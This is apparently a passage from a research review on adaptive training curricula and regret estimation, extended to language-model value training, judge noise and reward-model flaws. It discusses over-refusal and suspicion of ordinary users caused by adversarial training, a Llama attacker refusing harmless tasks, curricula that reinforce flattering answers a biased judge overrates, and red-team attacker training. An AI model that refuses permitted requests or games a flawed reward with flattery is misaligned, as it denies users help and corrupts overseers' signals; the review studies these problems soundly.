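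Learnability doesn't avoid the problem, because it would give the T-mazes its maximum score, as it does a coin toss.

Beukman and colleagues propose a stricter target, Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret. In its ideal form, training goes through several rounds:

1. Train the agent and the adversary as usual until they reach an equilibrium.
2. Set aside the levels that the adversary chose, and freeze the agent's behavior in every situation that can arise on them.
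3. Let a new adversary choose among the remaining levels, and train the agent only where its behavior is not frozen.
4. Repeat until the adversaries have between them chosen every level.

In the example, the agent guesses in T-mazes after the first round. The next step freezes that behavior, so the regret on T-mazes stays the same. Ordinary mazes look different, so the agent can now learn them, and its regret there can fall from 0.9 to 0. The largest regret on the remaining levels can't rise, because the agent can always keep its old policy there. The final policy is therefore still a minimax regret policy, but it is more useful than the first round's policy.

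Freezing can worsen the agent's performance in ordinary mazes. If one begins with the same view as a T-maze, the agent must act as it would in the T-maze until it sees something different, even if another action would be better.

The practical algorithm, ReMiDi, approximates these rounds with several stores of levels. It runs robust prioritized level replay on one store for a fixed number of steps, then starts another store and rejects any level where the agent's whole experience could have occurred on a level in an earlier store. The agent learns only from the parts of an episode that are distinguishable from earlier levels. ReMiDi uses a few rounds, such as four, instead of the full sequence.

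Beukman and colleagues gave the ordinary replay method exact regret, so bad estimates of regret can't explain its failures. When the adversary could choose T-mazes, the replay method trained on almost nothing else and did poorly on ordinary test mazes, while ReMiDi went on to train on other mazes and solved more of the test mazes. The pattern was similar when the adversary could blindfold the agent, although agents that had trained almost entirely blind still solved many test mazes.

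The clearest case was a game with 64 levers, only one of which was correct. The adversary could show the agent the correct lever or hide it, and hiding it multiplied the reward of ±1 by ten. With the answer hidden, even the best guess returns about −9.7 on average, so regret can't fall below about 19.7. With the answer visible, regret can't exceed 2. Replay trained almost exclusively on games with the answer hidden, and its agent failed even when it could see the correct lever. ReMiDi's agent guessed equally well and got every visible answer right.

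In a robotics version, some levels asked simulated robots to walk and others to guess an arbitrary action. The table shows the walking returns.

| Robot | Robust prioritized level replay | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | 257 |
| Half-cheetah | −19 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 344 |

Beukman and colleagues built these tasks to contain regret that training can't remove. They acknowledge that stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because one policy can often do well on every level and partly because the usual estimates of regret are imprecise. Better estimates could therefore make stagnation more common. ReMiDi also requires checking whether an experience could have occurred on an earlier level, which a program can do in a grid world but not in most realistic settings.

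A question about a drug overdose that either a nurse or a person in danger might send is the conversational equivalent of a T-maze. If that pair has the largest regret, the adversary will keep returning to it while the chatbot goes on praising hopeless business plans. Heavy penalties for severe failures make this more likely, as the tenfold reward did in the lever game, but without them regret would not pick out rare but dangerous mistakes. No one has measured stagnation in value training, so it is unclear how serious this problem is.

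A simpler safeguard is to score scenarios by learning progress, which drops to zero when the model stops improving. Gilewicz and colleagues tried this score with ACCEL on their four-legged robots. On the Go1 robot, it gave the highest success rate on moderately difficult random terrain, 64%. On structured terrain it reached 40%, compared with 45% for ACCEL with positive value loss. The score might therefore lower success rates on some terrain, but the experiment didn't test whether it prevents stagnation, because the terrains weren't designed to cause it.

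### Hard cases that teach the wrong odds

Stagnation leaves an agent with too little practice on some levels. A curriculum can also mislead an agent about how common some conditions are. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car on roads that are occasionally icy. The car usually can't see the ice in advance. Icy roads are hard, so an adaptive curriculum selects many of them, and the car learns to drive slowly even in fair weather.

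A small increase in the share of icy training roads can change which policy is better. In an invented example, driving fast scores 1 on a dry road and −20 on ice, while driving slowly always scores 0.5. If 1% of roads are icy, driving fast averages 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 20 = 0.79, so it is the better policy. If half the training roads are icy, it averages −9.5. Driving slowly becomes the better policy once more than about 2.4% of roads are icy.

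This mistake arises only when the agent can't observe the relevant fact. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hidden fact θ, given what the agent has seen so far, is

P(θ | history) ∝ P(θ) × P(history | θ)

The curriculum changes P(θ), the overall frequency of the fact in training. This makes no difference when the history reveals the fact, as when the car can detect the ice, provided that training includes every case that can occur in deployment. When the history leaves the fact uncertain, the agent learns to act on the odds it encountered in training.

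One remedy is for the curriculum to control everything except the hidden fact, which the developer draws from its true distribution. Jiang and colleagues call this naive grounding. It works well when the hidden fact affects only the final reward, as in a choice between two doors. But the car would encounter ice as rarely in training as on real roads, so it might never learn to handle a skid.

Their algorithm, SAMPLR, keeps the extra practice on ice but corrects what the car learns from it. The curriculum still chooses the levels, so the car often drives on ice. At each step, a belief model uses the car's observations so far to calculate how likely each possible state of the road would be at real-world frequencies. The algorithm samples a state from those probabilities, simulates the car's action there, and trains on the simulated result instead of the actual one. Before the car has any sign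 of ice, it therefore almost always trains as if the road were dry. Once it has begun to skid, the belief model assigns a high probability to ice, and the car learns how to drive on it.

Jiang and colleagues prove that, at equilibrium, a policy trained with SAMPLR is optimal under the true odds in every situation that training covers. In two test domains, SAMPLR produced robust policies where robust prioritized level replay failed because of the skewed odds. The method requires a simulator that can restart from any given state, and the developer must know or estimate the true odds. Beukman and colleagues add that an adversary can stop choosing some levels altogether, a case SAMPLR's guarantee doesn't cover.

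### Whether hostile prompts make a model suspicious

For a language model, the most important hidden fact is often what the user intends. Suppose that one in 1,000 people who ask how to get into a locked phone has stolen it, and that thieves are five times as likely as owners to mention being in a hurry. Among real users who mention being in a hurry, about one in 200 is a thief. If half the users in training are thieves, five in six of those who mention it are thieves. A model that has learned the training odds will treat a hurried owner as a probable thief.

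Blatantly harmful requests do little damage in this way because their intent is obvious. The damage comes from harmful requests that look ordinary, which are the kind an adversary learns to write. The better it disguises them, the more they overlap with honest requests, and the more the odds that a request in training is harmful matter.

Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, is the most visible sign of such suspicion, and several studies of contests between attackers and defenders have measured it. The share of harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered fell by 1 to 19 percentage points in the models that Liu and colleagues trained, and by 29 points in AdvGame's Llama model. Liu and colleagues' largest drop was in a Llama model whose safeguards had been removed, so part of that drop may just be ordinary caution returning.

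Over-refusal can also feed back into the curriculum when one model is both attacker and defender. Liu and colleagues report that in some Llama runs, after about 200 steps, the attacker began refusing to rewrite the seed prompts, including harmless ones. A version of the model that did this also refused harmless requests slightly more often as the defender. They attribute the behavior to the original Llama model's known tendency to refuse too much, and the Qwen models didn't show it.

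None of this proves that skewed odds are the cause. Training could also teach a model to react to particular words. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of "How to kill a python process", a routine computing question that a model may refuse because it resembles a violent one. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces over-refusal to such cues. The harmful requests used in safety training also contain harmless words and phrases, which the model learns to associate with refusing.

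*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) tested this kind of association with five versions of a training set, all with the same 256 harmful requests. In each version, a stock refusal sentence appeared only before the answers to about 51 requests that contained a particular keyword. The researchers then tried 50 harmless requests for each keyword and found that false refusals depended on both how uniform the refusals were and which words they accompanied. Even a neutral stock opening that didn't mention safety led to more false refusals than training on the explanations alone.

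The two accounts are closely related, because a model that has met "kill" almost only in violent requests has learned the wrong odds that the word signals violence, just as the car has learned the wrong odds of ice. But the accounts suggest different remedies. Replacing stock refusals with individual explanations weakens the association with particular words, while adding harmless requests changes the odds in the training data.

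There is some evidence for the second remedy too. *FalseReject* (2025), a training set designed to reduce over-refusal, did so in models without step-by-step reasoning, with little loss of general ability. Reasoning models trained only on general examples already answered almost everything, including harmful requests. Adding the new data made them much safer, with near-perfect results on over-refusal tests. Xue and colleagues also report a better balance between resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless requests when fine-tuning takes the trigger words into account.

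Half of Self-RedTeam's seed prompts are harmless, which serves the same purpose, but the other half still implies a far larger share of attackers than most chatbots are likely to meet. None of these experiments ran a direct test, which would vary only the share of hostile users and keep the prompts and the style of the answers the same.

Refusal rates may also miss much of the problem. The harmless prompts in these tests are written to resemble attacks, so the results are weak evidence of how a model treats ordinary users. A suspicious model might answer every question but add warnings, demand a reason, or treat an upset person as a manipulator. Adversarial training against flattery could teach similar habits, since a model that mostly encounters users seeking praise may learn to doubt anyone who is pleased with their own work.

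A developer could in principle adapt SAMPLR to conversation. The adversary would still write the opening, but from then on the simulated user's intention would follow the realistic odds given the conversation so far. For a single question and answer, naive grounding would be enough, because the intention affects only the score. Both methods would require an estimate of how often real users with each kind of request mean harm. The right answer would also depend on the severity of the harm, because even a rare harm can justify caution if it is severe enough.

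### Level generators that collapse

A neural network that builds levels can go wrong in ways a random generator can't. In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) studied why PAIRED, which uses such a network as its adversary, did worse in practice than its theory suggests. In the maze task, the adversary had to set more than 169 parameters before it received any reward, and the two agents training on its levels kept changing while it learned. It often settled early on a narrow set of designs. In mazes with up to 60 blocks, its layouts became emptier as training went on.

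In car racing, the protagonist fell behind the antagonist early and never caught up. Because PAIRED estimates regret as the gap between the two, a simple track that only the antagonist could drive still scored highly. After about 2 million steps, the tracks became much simpler. After 5 million, the protagonist still couldn't drive around plain circular tracks. The antagonist, trained with the same algorithm on the same tracks, found them easy.

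Mediratta and colleagues tried two main remedies. An entropy bonus rewards the adversary and the agents for keeping their choices varied. Behavioral cloning trains the protagonist to copy the antagonist's actions, and in a two-way version the antagonist also copies the protagonist. The table gives the average success rate on 12 unfamiliar mazes after training with 25 blocks.

| Method | Success rate |
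|---|---|
| PAIRED | 24% |
| With entropy bonus | 45% |
| With one-way copying | 18% |
| With two-way copying | 18% |
| With entropy bonus and one-way copying | 59% |
| With entropy bonus and two-way copying | 39% |
| Robust prioritized level replay | 64% |

Copying helped only in combination with the entropy bonus, and not on every task. In car racing, the best combination used two-way copying and outperformed robust prioritized level replay. In mazes with up to 60 blocks, the entropy bonus worked best without copying.

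The effect of copying also varied among robots. Gilewicz and colleagues found that one-way copying changed PAIRED's success rate on moderately difficult random terrain by at most 1.3 percentage points on any of their five robots. Two-way copying reduced that rate to 0.2% on the Go2 robot, but on Spot it produced the best result of any method on structured terrain, 23% compared with 15% for plain PAIRED.

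A similar problem is well documented in language models. The attackers that Tava and Liu and colleagues trained against an unchanging model came to rely on a few disguises. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-Red* that attackers trained at OpenAI with a single defender often settled on a narrow class of strategies, even when the defender was also learning. Training with many defenders, each robust in different ways, gave the attacker an incentive to look for each one's particular weaknesses. In the maze work, the nearest equivalent would be an adversary that builds levels for a varied group of agents.

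### What a proof of convergence covers

The collapses described above show that PAIRED may never reach the equilibrium that its guarantee assumes. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, change the game so that they can prove convergence. Their adversary doesn't build levels. It learns a probability yᵢ for each level in a fixed set, and the objective is

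min over agents of max over y of [ Σᵢ yᵢ × scoreᵢ + α × H(y) ]

The score can be regret. H(y) is the entropy of the adversary's probabilities over levels, which is highest when all levels are equally likely, and α sets its weight. The entropy term gives the adversary a single best response to any agent, which is to choose each level with probability proportional to e^(score/α). The adversary learns much faster than the agent, so it can stay close to this response as the agent changes.

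The entropy term also reduces stagnation. If two T-mazes each have a regret of 1 and an ordinary maze has a regret of 0.9, then with α = 0.1 the ordinary maze gets 16% of the training instead of none. But once its regret falls to 0.5, its share is only 0.3%. This fits the view of Beukman and colleagues that stronger entropy terms can help but don't solve the underlying problem.

By the theorem, the algorithm will find a nearly stationary policy, meaning one that small changes can barely improve against the adversary's best response. The upper bound on the number of steps grows as 1/ε⁴ when the tolerance ε is small, so halving ε can multiply the bound by 16.

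This is weaker than the minimax regret guarantee that makes regret attractive. A stationary policy may be only locally good, and a very different policy might have a much smaller worst case. The theorem also guarantees only that some policy produced during training meets the condition, not that the last one does. It assumes a fixed, finite set of levels and a policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. Applying it to regret still requires knowing the best achievable return on each level.

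The proof doesn't cover learnability, because it relies on the adversary gaining exactly what the agent loses. That holds for regret, but an agent that improves from a 10% to a 50% success rate raises the learnability score. Monette and colleagues also replaced levels during training and used a different learning algorithm in their experiments, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to the versions they tested. With exact regret, their method did best on the hardest mazes. In XLand-Minigrid, it clearly beat earlier methods only when it used learnability.

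Monette and colleagues' work also bears on how to extend learnability to graded scores. They found that the variance of an agent's returns was misleading in several tasks because it was often high on levels where the agent did very badly. To favor levels of medium difficulty, they multiplied the standard deviation of returns by a bell curve centered on the average return across all levels. A similar correction might have helped in Eva, which uses a judge that gives graded scores, since choosing prompts by variance did worse there than choosing them at random.

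### Agents that lose the ability to learn

A curriculum may also keep supplying useful levels to an agent that can no longer learn much from them. In *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in Kinetix, a collection of two-dimensional physics puzzles. Small levels have up to 7 shapes and one joint, while large ones have up to 16 shapes and six joints. Each agent trained for 2 billion steps in 2,048 parallel copies of the environment, and the researchers repeated every run five times.

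With prioritized level replay, the network's parameters grew larger during training at every level size, and most of all in large levels. In large levels, the network's value predictions also became much worse at ranking situations from bad to good, its internal representations grew more alike, and performance was lowest.

In large levels, positive value loss stayed high while the success rate and learnability were low. Obando-Ceron and colleagues take this as a sign that the curriculum kept favoring levels from which the agent was learning little, much as in regret stagnation. The agent could be the cause rather than the levels. However, the paper's listed settings use Maximum Monte Carlo to score levels for replay, so high positive value loss doesn't necessarily mean that the curriculum favored those levels.

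To test whether the damage mattered, they kept the same curriculum and changed how the agent learned. One change, weight clipping, limits the size of each parameter in the value network after every update. Another, HL-Gauss, has that network spread its prediction over 51 ranges of possible values instead of giving one number, so a single large error causes a smaller correction. Weight clipping alone accounted for most of the benefit in large levels, and the combination did well at all three level sizes.

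The combination also helped the agent keep improving with longer training. When the researchers extended training on small levels from 2 to 5 billion steps, the ordinary agent's return declined, while the stabilized agent's kept rising. In another test, agents trained on small levels, then medium ones, then small ones again, and the stabilized agent retained more of what it had learned about medium levels.

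The same changes helped agents trained with ACCEL, Sampling for Learnability and domain randomization. Domain randomization doesn't adapt to the agent, so adaptive curricula can't be the only cause of the problem. But prioritized level replay showed larger gradients and worse value rankings than domain randomization, even though it scored higher. Obando-Ceron and colleagues don't claim that the curriculum caused the decline, or that any one symptom caused the poor performance.

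It seems clear that agents differ in how much they benefit from the same curriculum. The result of comparing two curricula can therefore partly reflect how well the agent responds to training, and it may depend on when training stops.

The evidence comes from one set of tasks and one learning algorithm, which uses a value network. GRPO has no value network, so part of the problem would not arise in the usual training of language models, but parameters could still grow and representations could still become less varied. A developer could test for this by comparing how quickly a new kind of good behavior is learned by a model that has been through long adversarial training and by one that has not. Without such a test, high regret late in training could mean that the adversary has found new weaknesses or that the model has stopped learning from the old ones.

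### How much an easy start explains

An adaptive curriculum changes several things, including the difficulty of the levels an agent starts with. Gilewicz and colleagues designed their comparison of 14 curricula to separate the effect of starting difficulty from the effect of selection. Two controls had no selection. One reduced every random terrain to a tenth of its full difficulty, and the other reduced each by a random amount. Each run lasted 300 million steps on one robot and 1 billion on the others. The "structured" test had seven kinds of terrain absent from training.

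The results for the robot Barkour show why both controls matter. The random test levels had a quarter of the full difficulty.

| Training levels | Random terrain | Structured terrain |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization, full range | 21% | 22% |
| Random, all easy | 60% | 28% |
| Random, mixed difficulty | 36% | 34% |
| Robust prioritized level replay | 34% | 37% |
| Replay scored by learnability | 31% | 45% |
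| ACCEL | 55% | 38% |
| Roboticists' terrain curriculum | 60% | 43% |

On random terrain, agents trained on easy levels without selection did as well as those trained with the best curriculum. Those test levels were fairly mild, so they resembled the easy training levels. On structured terrain, the agents trained on easy levels were far behind, and replay scored by learnability, which had ranked near the bottom on random terrain, ranked first. Testing only on random terrain would have missed most of the benefit of selection.

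Selecting levels also helped with Go1 and Barkour. On random terrain, robust prioritized level replay did better than domain randomization with these two robots, although both methods draw new levels from the same full range. It brought no improvement on the other three robots. On W01-TEK, for which most levels were fairly easy, agents trained on random levels of mixed difficulty reached 58.5% on structured terrain, close to the 59.0% reached with the best curriculum.

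How much of a curriculum's benefit comes from an easy start therefore depends on the robot as well as the terrain. The rankings might also change with longer training, since success rates on Go1 and Barkour were still rising when training ended. The replay methods spent a fifth to a quarter of their steps scoring levels without learning from them, so their results already account for the steps used to select levels.

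Language-model studies seldom separate these effects as carefully. Most of eva's gain remained when it rewrote random prompts, or prompts on which Gemma already earned high rewards, probably the easier ones. Finding the model's weak points therefore added little, but the robot results suggest that selection may help only in situations unlike those in training. For value training, a fair comparison would need a control that uses milder versions of the same scenarios and a test that uses different kinds of conversation.

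## Whether regret can be measured in a conversation

Several of the best results for regret, such as ACCEL's in the mouse experiments, relied on a program that could check the agent's return and calculate the best possible one. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* notes that calculating regret is already intractable for many complex control tasks. In a conversation, a judge's score has to serve as the return, and nobody knows what the best possible answer would score.

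### What the sampled estimate measures

The usual stand-in for regret is the best score among several sampled answers minus their average score. Eva uses it with graded scores, and Faro and colleagues use it with pass/fail scores.

Its expected value is easy to derive for pass/fail scores. Suppose each answer passes with probability p, and the model gives n independent answers. The best score is 1 unless all n answers fail, which happens with probability (1 − p)^n. The average score is p in expectation. So:

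expected estimate = 1 − (1 − p)^n − p = (1 − p) × [1 − (1 − p)^(n−1)]

If a passing answer exists, the true regret is 1 − p. The estimate is therefore the true regret multiplied by the chance of seeing at least one pass in n − 1 answers. That chance is close to 1 when the model often succeeds, so the estimate is accurate. When the model almost always fails, both the chance and the estimate are close to 0.

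With two answers, the formula becomes p(1 − p), which is exactly learnability. The table shows how it changes with more answers.

| Success rate | Learnability | Estimate, 4 answers | Estimate, 8 answers | Estimate, 64 answers | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
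| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

When regret is estimated from four answers per scenario, a scenario the model handles half the time scores three times as high as one it fails 95% of the time, although the second has almost twice the true regret. The estimate peaks at a success rate of 37% with four answers, 26% with eight, and 6% with 64. Sampling more answers therefore moves the curriculum toward harder scenarios, but the estimate stays at zero for a scenario the model always fails.

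The chatbot that praises every hopeless business plan belongs in the top row. Graded scores would raise its estimated regret only slightly. Suppose four flattering answers score 2, 2, 3 and 3 out of 10, and an honest answer would score 9. The estimate is the best observed score minus the average, 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, while the true regret is 9 − 2.5 = 6.5.

Eva estimates regret using the best observed answer instead of the best possible one. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the estimate, and that the size of the bias depends on how far the model is from the optimal policy. They expect the estimate to become more accurate as the model improves. That is plausible for general helpfulness, where most prompts get some good answers. But a low estimate keeps the business plans out of training, so the model may never improve on them enough for the estimate to become accurate.

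### Finding a better answer for comparison

One remedy is to have a stronger model answer the same prompt, much as PAIRED uses its antagonist. The estimated regret is then the stronger model's score minus the trained model's average score. If the scores are right, this estimate can't on average exceed the true regret, because no model can beat the best possible answer.

*Guide, Then Let Go* (2026) uses a gap of this kind to train agents, though not to choose their tasks. A student model learns by GRPO and also from a teacher model. The teacher's guidance gets more weight when the student is far behind, and the method withdraws the teacher permanently once the gap has closed. A developer could use the same gap to rank scenarios, but it would miss any weakness that both models share, such as flattery, which is common among chatbots. A developer training the strongest model available would also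 have no stronger model to compare it with.

Another remedy is to show the model the written principles and let it answer again. Kutasov and colleagues did this with a temporary system prompt and produced better training answers. *PolicyAlign* (2026) builds a training method on the same idea. The student answers without being given the safety policy, and training moves its next-word predictions toward those of a teacher that has it.

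A developer could measure regret as the model's score with the principles in view minus its score without them. The business plan scenario would have high regret if the chatbot answers honestly only when reminded to. The measure also helps separate a bad disposition from a lack of ability. If a model gets a child's medicine dose wrong even with the principles in view, the cause is probably a lack of knowledge.

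The reminded model may be a poor standard for measuring regret, though. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) reports that a teacher shown a safety constitution gave short, cautious answers with much less variety. Such answers may be close to ideal for a dangerous request, but they would be poor advice on a business plan, so regret measured against them would be too low. If the judge also preferred caution, the estimate would show regret in scenarios where the model's ordinary, more helpful answer was already better.

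The simplest remedy is to sample more answers. If the chatbot is honest once in fifty tries, about 150 answers give a 95% chance of seeing at least one honest answer. Sampling more takes a lot of compute in long conversations, and it makes the estimate more sensitive to errors in the scores.

### How noisy scores attract the curriculum

So far, the judge's scores have been exact. Now suppose that the judge adds a random error to each score, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. If a model gives four equally good answers, regret is zero, but the highest score will exceed the lowest by about 2.1s on average and the mean by about 1.0s. With 64 equally good answers, the highest score will exceed the mean by about 2.3s on average.

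*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured the size of such errors. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each scored the same pair of answers to each of 29 tasks 50 times, on a scale from 1 to 10. Repeated scores of the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6, and this noise made up 44.7% of the total variance in scores. By the formula above, the highest and lowest scores of four equally good answers would differ by about 1.2 points. A scenario with four such answers would therefore rank above one where the answers really differ by one point and the judge is perfectly consistent.

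The noise seems to vary a great deal between tasks, so it would change the ranking more than uniform noise, which would raise every estimate by a similar amount. When Yagubyan's judges had to pick the better of two answers, they departed from their usual choice in 13.6% of trials on average. The rate averaged 2.9% across the 14 most stable tasks and 23.6% across the other 15. Sorting the tasks by this rate exaggerates the contrast, but the judges never changed their choice on some tasks and did so in 56% of trials on one. Coding, writing and reasoning tended to be less stable than factual knowledge, although the differences between categories were not statistically significant. The judges were small, older models, and the two answers were deliberately close in quality, so the percentages may not hold for current systems.

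A curriculum that follows the estimate will therefore drift toward scenarios the judge scores unreliably, which probably include ambiguous dilemmas. When a user asks whether to report a friend's minor tax fraud, a judge might give more weight to loyalty in one reading and to honesty in the next, so the scores will vary even if all the answers are thoughtful. GRPO makes this worse because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the scores, so even small random differences produce a full-sized update and the model learns from noise.

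The top-scoring answer can also change when the same judge scores the same answers again. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) describes a test in which one judge scored eight attempts at each of 39 tables, three times each. All three scores agreed for 68.6% of the attempts, but the same attempt or attempts came top every time for only 41% of the tables. This instability especially affects estimates that depend on the maximum score.

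Developers can reduce the noise. Turning off random sampling in Yagubyan's judges cut the rate of changed choices to 2.8% for one and 7.9% for the other. Averaging repeated scores also works, but halving the noise takes four times as many scores. Scoring the winning answer once more and using only the new score takes less computation. The winner's first score is partly due to luck, which doesn't carry over to the new score. Rutherford and colleagues rerun an agent's worst levels for the same reason.

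Developers could also estimate the noise and subtract it. *p1* (2026) does something similar to choose user prompts for comparing system prompts. It measures how much the average reward varies between system prompts, then subtracts the part that comes from random differences between responses. Without the subtraction, it would tend to favor prompts with a 50% success rate, where responses vary most. For a curriculum, developers could score each answer several times and subtract the judge's own variance from the variance between answers.

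### Errors that repeated scoring doesn't remove

Averaging repeated scores doesn't remove an error that a judge makes every time. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found that each judge was consistent but wrong in its own direction, so repeating the scoring only gave a more precise estimate of the wrong value. The best judge came closer to a trained human rater than a second trained rater did, but only on one of four sets of essays.

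A judge's consistent mistakes can look like regret. Suppose three honest answers deserve 6 out of 10 and get it, and a fourth answer deserves 3 but gets 9 because the judge favors warm, confident praise. The estimated regret is the highest score minus the mean, 9 − 6.75 = 2.25, so the curriculum selects the scenario and the update reinforces the flattering answer. The gap closes only when all the answers are flattering. A curriculum that maximizes this estimate therefore selects the scenarios where a flaw in the reward model is easiest to exploit.

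*On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) offers some evidence that errors in the reward model matter for selection. It compared choosing prompts by the gap between rewards with choosing them by preference variance, or how much the predicted preferences between a prompt's answers vary. Choosing by the gap did worse, and the difference was largest with the smallest and least reliable of three reward models. In Eva's experiments, however, choosing by the gap did better than choosing by the variance of rewards, so neither rule is clearly safer in general.

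Some judge errors also spread well beyond the scenarios in which they occur. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) ran 814 reinforcement learning experiments in which small models learned to answer factual questions or admit that they didn't know. An answer earned a reward of 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" earned 0.5. The judge had to be strict, because models trained with a lenient one learned to answer everything.

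The 750 training questions for Llama 3.1 8B included 12 about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Republic, that the model answered correctly. A strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. On questions not used in training, the trained model refused to name 98% of the former states' capitals it had previously gotten right, but it still named the capitals of present-day states. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the model got 94% of the refused capitals right, so training had not erased that information.

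Editing only those 12 verdicts in a copy of a judge's decisions confirmed the cause. The model refused 5% of the former capitals when all 12 answers were accepted and 90% when all 12 were rejected. A majority vote of five judges still removed 85% of these capitals in one model and 95% in the other, because the judges shared the same uncertainty.

The result was different when Yue and Vance built a grader that rewarded wrong answers without any pattern. The model learned those answers for the training questions but was no more likely than chance to give rewarded wrong answers to new ones. For value training, a judge's bias about a recognizable kind of situation is therefore probably more dangerous than the same number of scattered mistakes.

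The training questions were fixed, but an adaptive curriculum might amplify the effect. Suppose a judge rejects a correct answer and the model says "I don't know" in two of its four attempts. The scores are 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.5, so the estimated regret is 0.25. The curriculum would keep choosing such questions until the model always said "I don't know", and then the estimate would drop to zero.

### Searching for the reward model's failures

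A developer could look for a reward model's flaws before a curriculum can exploit them. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) introduced REFORM, which uses a reward model's own scores to find answers it scores incorrectly and then retrains it on them.

A reward model learns from pairs in which people preferred one answer to the other. REFORM looks for a new version of the preferred answer that scores below the rejected one, or a new version of the rejected answer that scores above the preferred one. The method has to know which kind of answer it is writing without relying on the scores, and it does this by choosing the writer:

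1. To write good answers with low scores, it uses a model trained on the preferences. At each step, it takes the five likeliest next tokens and chooses among them to lower the reward, with a term meant to keep the text fluent.
2. To write bad answers with high scores, it uses a model trained on the reversed preferences and chooses tokens that raise the reward.
3. It does this for the 5% of training pairs that the reward model separates most confidently, since earlier work suggests that such pairs influence training most.
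4. It keeps the answers that reverse the correct order, adds them to the data with the correct label, and trains the reward model again from scratch.

In one example from REFORM, a user asked how to attack a financial institution and manipulate prices. Both answers in the original data explained ways to do it, and the reward model scored them 3.3 and 2.1. REFORM found a refusal with odd spelling and capitals that scored −1.2. Training a language model on scores like these would push it to help with the attack rather than refuse clumsily. The example also shows that preference data can record which of two bad answers people preferred without including a good one.

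Pathmanathan and Huang tested REFORM on two datasets about helpfulness and harm. They added a small number of pairs, raising Anthropic's set from 42,537 to 46,790 and BeaverTails from 73,907 to 81,297. The retrained models were more robust on average when another model made answers wordier, repeated harmful phrases, misspelled harmful words or put them in capitals, though capitals were a partial exception. Accuracy on unaltered test pairs fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on Anthropic's set and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails. When they fine-tuned the existing BeaverTails reward model on only the new examples instead of training from scratch, accuracy dropped to about 52%, close to guessing.

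Language models trained on BeaverTails with the repaired reward models gave answers that were slightly less harmful and about as readable as before.

This is encouraging for a curriculum, because a developer could repair the judge between rounds of scenario selection. But the robustness tests changed only the surface of answers. A preference for flattery is harder to fix this way, because REFORM's writers learn what a good answer is from the same preferences as the reward model. If people preferred flattery in that data, the writer of "good" answers would flatter too, and the search would miss the problem. Even before the repair, the reward models disagreed with the human label on about a third of ordinary pairs. Pathmanathan and Huang say that REFORM can't find every failure, and they don't claim that it makes reward models robust in general.

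### When there is no agreed best answer

All these remedies assume that a best answer exists and is merely hard to find or recognize. That assumption fails when principles conflict. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, give the example of a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. A model should be accurate, refer people to experts and avoid causing needless anxiety. The best answer depends on how one ranks these aims, and the principles don't supply a ranking. In two widely used safety datasets, Buyl and colleagues found that human annotators often made this choice arbitrarily. They also found that GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made it quite differently from people.

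The regret of an answer depends on how much weight each quality gets. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.3 for reassurance, and a gentle answer scores 0.4 and 0.9. If accuracy gets 80% of the weight, the frank answer scores 0.78 overall and the gentle one 0.50, so a model that always gives the frank answer has no regret. If reassurance gets 80%, the scores are 0.42 and 0.80, and the same model has a regret of 0.38. Without agreed weights, regret is undefined. If the judge's weights change from one call to the next, both answers will sometimes appear to have regret, and training can't remove it.

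In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for such conflicts by drawing 150,000 random pairs from a list of over 3,000 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations. Three models wrote requests that set the two values in each pair against each other, along with versions in which the user already favored one of the values. One request asked for an unqualified promise to a company's board that moving to the cloud would halve its computing costs.

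Twelve models answered over 300,000 of these requests. For each value, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers from strongly opposing it (0) to strongly favoring it (6), and the researchers used this scale to rate each response. At least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 requests, and most of the models disagreed substantially on more than 70,000.

Zhang and colleagues then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published Model Spec, using Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges. A majority of the judges flagged all five answers as breaking or possibly breaking the rules in 9.7% of cases where the models disagreed strongly, and in 0.7% of cases where the models disagreed little. In some of the flagged cases, the rules contradicted each other. For instance, when a request could serve either research or harm, refusing violated the instruction to assume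 good intentions, while helping violated the safety rules.

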